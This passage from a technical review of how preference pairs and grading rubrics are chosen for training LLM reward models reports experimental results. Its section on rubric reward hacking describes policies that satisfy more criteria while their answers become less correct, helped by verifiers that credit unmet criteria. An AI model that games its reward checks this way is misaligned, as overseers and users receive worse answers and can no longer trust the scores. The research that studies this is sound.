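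For each prompt, Melikidze and colleagues collected one response from each of 30 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble estimated a range of plausible scores for each response, and a selection rule picked two responses for a large language model to judge. The researchers introduced two rules. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively under the most favorable plausible scores.

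They compared these with random pairs, the fixed rules described earlier, and three rules from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner finds the best option through paired comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best responses. The table shows the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model on four policy benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, where 1 is a perfect score.

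| Selection rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With the new rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, reward-model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The policy gains in those runs, 0.114 and 0.101, were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

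Always pairing a strong Qwen model with a weak one produced the largest policy gain, 0.137, without using uncertainty estimates. But it raised the reward-model score by only 0.100, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced Direct Preference Optimization with either of two other training algorithms.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues sample both responses from the current policy and add a bonus to the training objective for comparisons unlike those already in the data. They represent each response by a list of features and subtract one list from the other to get a difference ψ. The size of the bonus is

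γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where γ sets the scale and V sums up the differences in earlier comparisons. Suppose V starts at 1 in every direction and 99 comparisons have each added 1 in one of them. The bonus in that direction is then a tenth of the bonus in a direction that no comparison has covered. V records which differences labelers have seen and ignores how they voted, so repeated comparisons shrink the bonus even if the votes split evenly.

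During training, the bonus does the most to raise the probability of unfamiliar responses that the policy has become less likely to produce. It is meant to keep the policy from dropping a promising kind of answer after a few labels happen to go against it.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO, over three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.6%, against 40.1% for POPO and 36.1% for ordinary DPO. On held-out prompts like those in training, it led POPO by only 0.9 percentage points. On programming problems, where test results decided the preferences, it solved 18.8% of the medium problems, compared with 15.2% for the best of the other methods.

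They also tested a version that paired a response from the previous policy with one from the starting model. The win rate fell from 92.5% to 91.7%, and the average reward fell from 0.21 to −2.63. They suggest that such pairs are often so easy to rank that the policy learns little from them about choosing between competitive responses.

### Whether active selection finds near-optimal pairs

Most of these methods are not designed to select excellent responses. If uncertainty were unrelated to quality, choosing the most uncertain pair would leave the share of near-optimal pairs at the original 10 in 100,000. In the data that Melikidze and colleagues collected, the responses that InfoMax chose for their uncertainty scored 3.41 on average, compared with 4.04 for randomly chosen ones. The researchers explain that large recent models reliably scored near the maximum, while small older models were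 erratic and therefore harder to predict.

Double Thompson sampling looks for pairs of strong answers. In its simplest form, it draws a reward model at random from an ensemble and takes the response that model ranks first. It then repeats the draw until it gets a different response. This version never chooses a response that no model ranks first. If six of ten models rank A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first, it compares A with B 71% of the time.

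The method can only choose from the responses it has. If all 16 came from one policy, even a perfect judge that always picked the top two would find about 1,090 near-optimal pairs in 100,000, as calculated earlier. Melikidze and colleagues could get strong answers more easily because many of their 30 models were much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model they trained. Their double Thompson sampling data was probably closer to a near-optimal dataset than any other in the table except the MaxMinLCB data, but training on either gave worse results than training on random pairs.

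The researchers blame the small gaps between paired responses, which averaged 0.27 points on the judge's scale for double Thompson sampling, compared with 0.96 for random pairs. But these datasets also had few weak responses, so the reward model had few examples of bad answers to learn from. RewardBench 2 averages results from six categories, only one of which focuses on similar answers. Double Thompson sampling also did well with the two other training algorithms when the dataset was large. The experiment is good evidence against collecting only pairs of strong responses, but it didn't test adding some of these pairs to an ordinary dataset.

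*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite result for double Thompson sampling, which was the best of the methods tested and reached high performance with far fewer labels than random selection. The method also clearly beat one that favored responses with high predicted rewards but ignored uncertainty. The study kept the language model fixed and used the reward model to choose the best of several responses, which depends heavily on ranking the strongest candidates. Comparisons between likely winners may therefore help more when the reward model is used to pick the best response than when it has to recognize many kinds of bad answer.

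*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar test, in which reward models choose the best of eight responses. Its selection method beat five alternatives according to two judges. But the method selected from existing pairs in Anthropic's data, and a selection rule can't find comparisons between excellent answers if they aren't in the dataset.

AERO comes closest to combining quality with uncertainty. For prompts that go to the labeler, Singhal and colleagues pair the response that one reward model scores highest with the response whose relative score is most uncertain. The first response is likely to be strong, but the second can be of any quality, and the filter removes most pairs that the models score as close.

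A developer who wanted near-optimal pairs could instead consider only responses that at least one reward model ranks first, then choose the pair with the greatest variance in predicted choice. This would favor strong answers that differ in substance, like the two explanations of the gold order, over two polished paraphrases.

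## Strong answers from other models and written grading criteria

Developers can also get excellent responses from a stronger model, either by using its responses directly or by having it rewrite the policy's. In the earlier example, pairing two responses from a strong model gave 4,000 near-optimal pairs out of 100,000 without any search. But these responses also differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to quality.

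### How a reward model can learn the source

Language models leave clues to their identity in what they write. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. The same method could barely distinguish responses that one model had produced at different sampling settings, so pairs from a single policy contain few such clues.

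Suppose developers always pair a strong model's response with one of the policy's, and labelers prefer the strong model's 90% of the time. A reward model that recognizes only the source will then be 90% accurate and will learn to score the strong model's responses 2.2 points higher. It can't rank the policy's own responses by quality, but the policy can raise its score by copying phrases the strong model often uses.

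Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in *More is Less*, where they trained six small models on 10,000 safety prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. The loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups of responses. But the resulting models complied with harmful requests more often than models trained on pairs of their own responses. When they trained other models on general prompts, the source of the responses made little difference to benchmark scores. Both experiments used Direct Preference Optimization, so they show the effect on policies but not on a separate reward model.

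### From 5,000 prompts to 26 million pairs

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models trained on medical answers from two sources. For each of 5,000 prompts, they sampled two responses from the starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or two from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better of the two. They trained a separate reward model on each source's comparisons, then used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same base model. The researchers also tested the policies on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

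| Source of the compared responses | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Adding the Gemini pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, so the researchers suggest that the reward model learned superficial features from them that appeal to an AI judge. But both responses in each of those pairs came from Gemini, so recognizing the source could not have helped the reward model predict which one was preferred. The reward model trained only on Gemini pairs may have done badly because its training data contained few of the mistakes that a weak policy makes. Melikidze and colleagues' datasets of strong pairs may have had the same problem. The combined set also had twice as many comparisons, which could account for its higher win rate.

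Much larger datasets have produced better results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The responses in these pairs came from many different models, so they were mostly off-policy for any model later trained against the reward models. The 8-billion-parameter version beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Training a Llama policy against it raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while training against the team's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 31.6.

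The quality of the pairs mattered as well as their number. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, while training on 290,000 carefully checked pairs was enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry models can learn from off-policy responses at this scale, but note that specialized fields such as medicine rarely have so much data.

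Success on those benchmarks doesn't mean the reward model can rank every difficult pair. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 hard comparisons, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked only 61.0% of them correctly. The Skywork team had discarded pairs its annotators couldn't decide, which probably removed many comparisons between equally strong responses.

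### Refining a rubric with the two best responses

A rubric is a list of written, weighted criteria for grading a response. A language model called the verifier checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Developers can use a strong model's responses to write the criteria without teaching the policy that model's style, since phrasing affects the score only if a criterion mentions it. But a short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two strong responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues use the following procedure to break such ties:

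1. Ask a language model to write an initial rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. Score a pool of strong responses with the current rubric and take the top two.
3. Show both responses to the language model and ask it to improve the rubric so that it separates them. The model can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
4. Score the pool again with the new rubric and repeat.

In their medical example, a girl with a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, call it an emergency and recommend intravenous antibiotics. Both scored 18 out of 20 under the initial rubric. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion, worth two points, requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only the first response met this criterion. It also earned a point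 under another new one, for noting that the clot could affect other nerves. The final scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

The example also shows how much the ranking depends on the verifier. The verifier gave the first response four points for mentioning those other nerves and explaining the girl's eye pain and use of decongestants, but the response printed in the paper does neither. Without those points, it would have scored 21 and ranked below the second response. The points may be correct if the researchers shortened the responses for publication.

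### Results with good and great responses

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base against several versions of these rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote and refined the criteria, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini served as the verifier. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" version used a pool of responses from 16 leading models. The table gives each policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first two columns cover general prompts, one set filtered by hand and the other from the public comparison site LMArena.

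| Training method | General, filtered | General, LMArena | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
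| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Using better pairs and more of them helped in every domain, and diversity added a smaller gain. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then declined. The diverse rubrics delayed this over-optimization until late in training but did not prevent it.

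On health questions, the initial rubric did worse than the reward model trained on the starting policy's responses (21.7% against 26.8%), and refining it with one pair of great responses only closed the gap. The rubrics refined with four pairs did better, but GPT-4.1 had more opportunities to contribute to them. It compared several pairs of strong responses per prompt and described how they differed, while the reward model received one choice per prompt.

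The researchers also measured how often each rubric matched GPT-4.1's preferences. On pairs of stronger responses, sampled from Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 45.8% after one great pair and 49.2% after four. On pairs of weaker responses, from Qwen3-8B-Base, agreement stayed between 66% and 70%.

The researchers counted every tie as an error, so a score of 40.3% doesn't mean that the initial rubric was worse than a coin toss. If, for example, 30% of the stronger pairs tied under the initial rubric and 15% under the refined one, both rubrics would be right on about 58% of the pairs they could separate. If a coin toss then settled the ties, the initial rubric's accuracy would be 55.3% and the refined one's only 56.7%. The published accuracies don't show how much of the improvement came from breaking ties and how much from correcting wrong rankings.

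GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences for this test and judged the trained policies. The researchers chose this design so that disagreement between a rubric writer and a judge would not obscure the effect of the responses. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones. Benchmarks with criteria written by experts provide better evidence of real improvement. With the diverse rubrics instead of the initial ones, scores rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on a finance benchmark. However, these benchmarks also grade against lists of criteria, which may favor a policy trained to satisfy such lists.

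### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) shows that a policy can satisfy more criteria while its answers get worse. The team, which included three researchers who had worked on *Chasing the Tail*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with existing rubrics and checked its answers with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

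Some of the apparent progress came from verifier errors. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier on medical prompts, the three checking models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers often credited a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or credited a claim that the response had only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar failure with Qwen3-8B, whose training reward rose while stronger judges found that it met fewer of HealthBench's criteria.

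A stronger verifier solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving out unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible cause, but they did not test it by changing the weights.

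Refining a rubric with excellent responses may do little to correct that imbalance. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes to their health rubrics, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from good pairs and 43.5% from great ones. Great pairs more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts. A rubric may therefore need comparisons with flawed responses too. Still, a judge that did not use the rubrics found that the policies in *Chasing the Tail* improved, so rubric training doesn't necessarily make answers worse, though those policies started from a base model with more room to improve.

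### What the criteria leave out

As a policy improves, more of its responses meet the same criteria, so those criteria stop distinguishing between them. *RuACT* (2026) measured this during medical training of a 4-billion-parameter model. In 35.7% of cases, every sampled response to a prompt met a given criterion. The training algorithm compares each response with the average for its prompt, so a criterion that every response meets has no effect. Yet a separate AI judge found differences in quality for 71% of such criteria. Splitting these criteria into narrower ones raised the reward's agreement with that judge only from 57.7% to 60.8%.

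Some differences between responses become visible only when someone compares them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, whose rubric requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The paper's method compares responses during training to find new criteria, including ones that penalize such faults.

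A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that criteria written from the prompt alone lowered one judge's accuracy from 85.5% to 79.4% on one benchmark and from 62.0% to 60.8% on another. In *C2* (2026), low-quality rubrics lowered a Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 49.3%, while high-quality ones raised it to 74.7%. Some of the gap between the two groups comes from how they were defined, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one.

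People are better than models at writing down requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't ask for that. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B ranked 83.1% of pairs correctly with human-written criteria and 59.0% with its own. RubricBench also found that extra computation did not close this gap. Even with the human criteria, the model misranked about one pair in six.

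Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models describing good answers in general instead of what separates two close ones. Their method collects criteria from human preference data, focusing on pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or barely get right. It also has a language model write plausible but slightly worse alternatives to preferred responses. With the resulting criteria, the same judge scored 82.8%, almost as high as with the human criteria, but it still scored much lower on safety (83.8% against 92.5%).

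The training data came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but training on similar comparisons may still have helped. Many RubricBench pairs contrast a good response with one that only looks good, so good results on the benchmark don't show that the learned criteria could rank two excellent responses.
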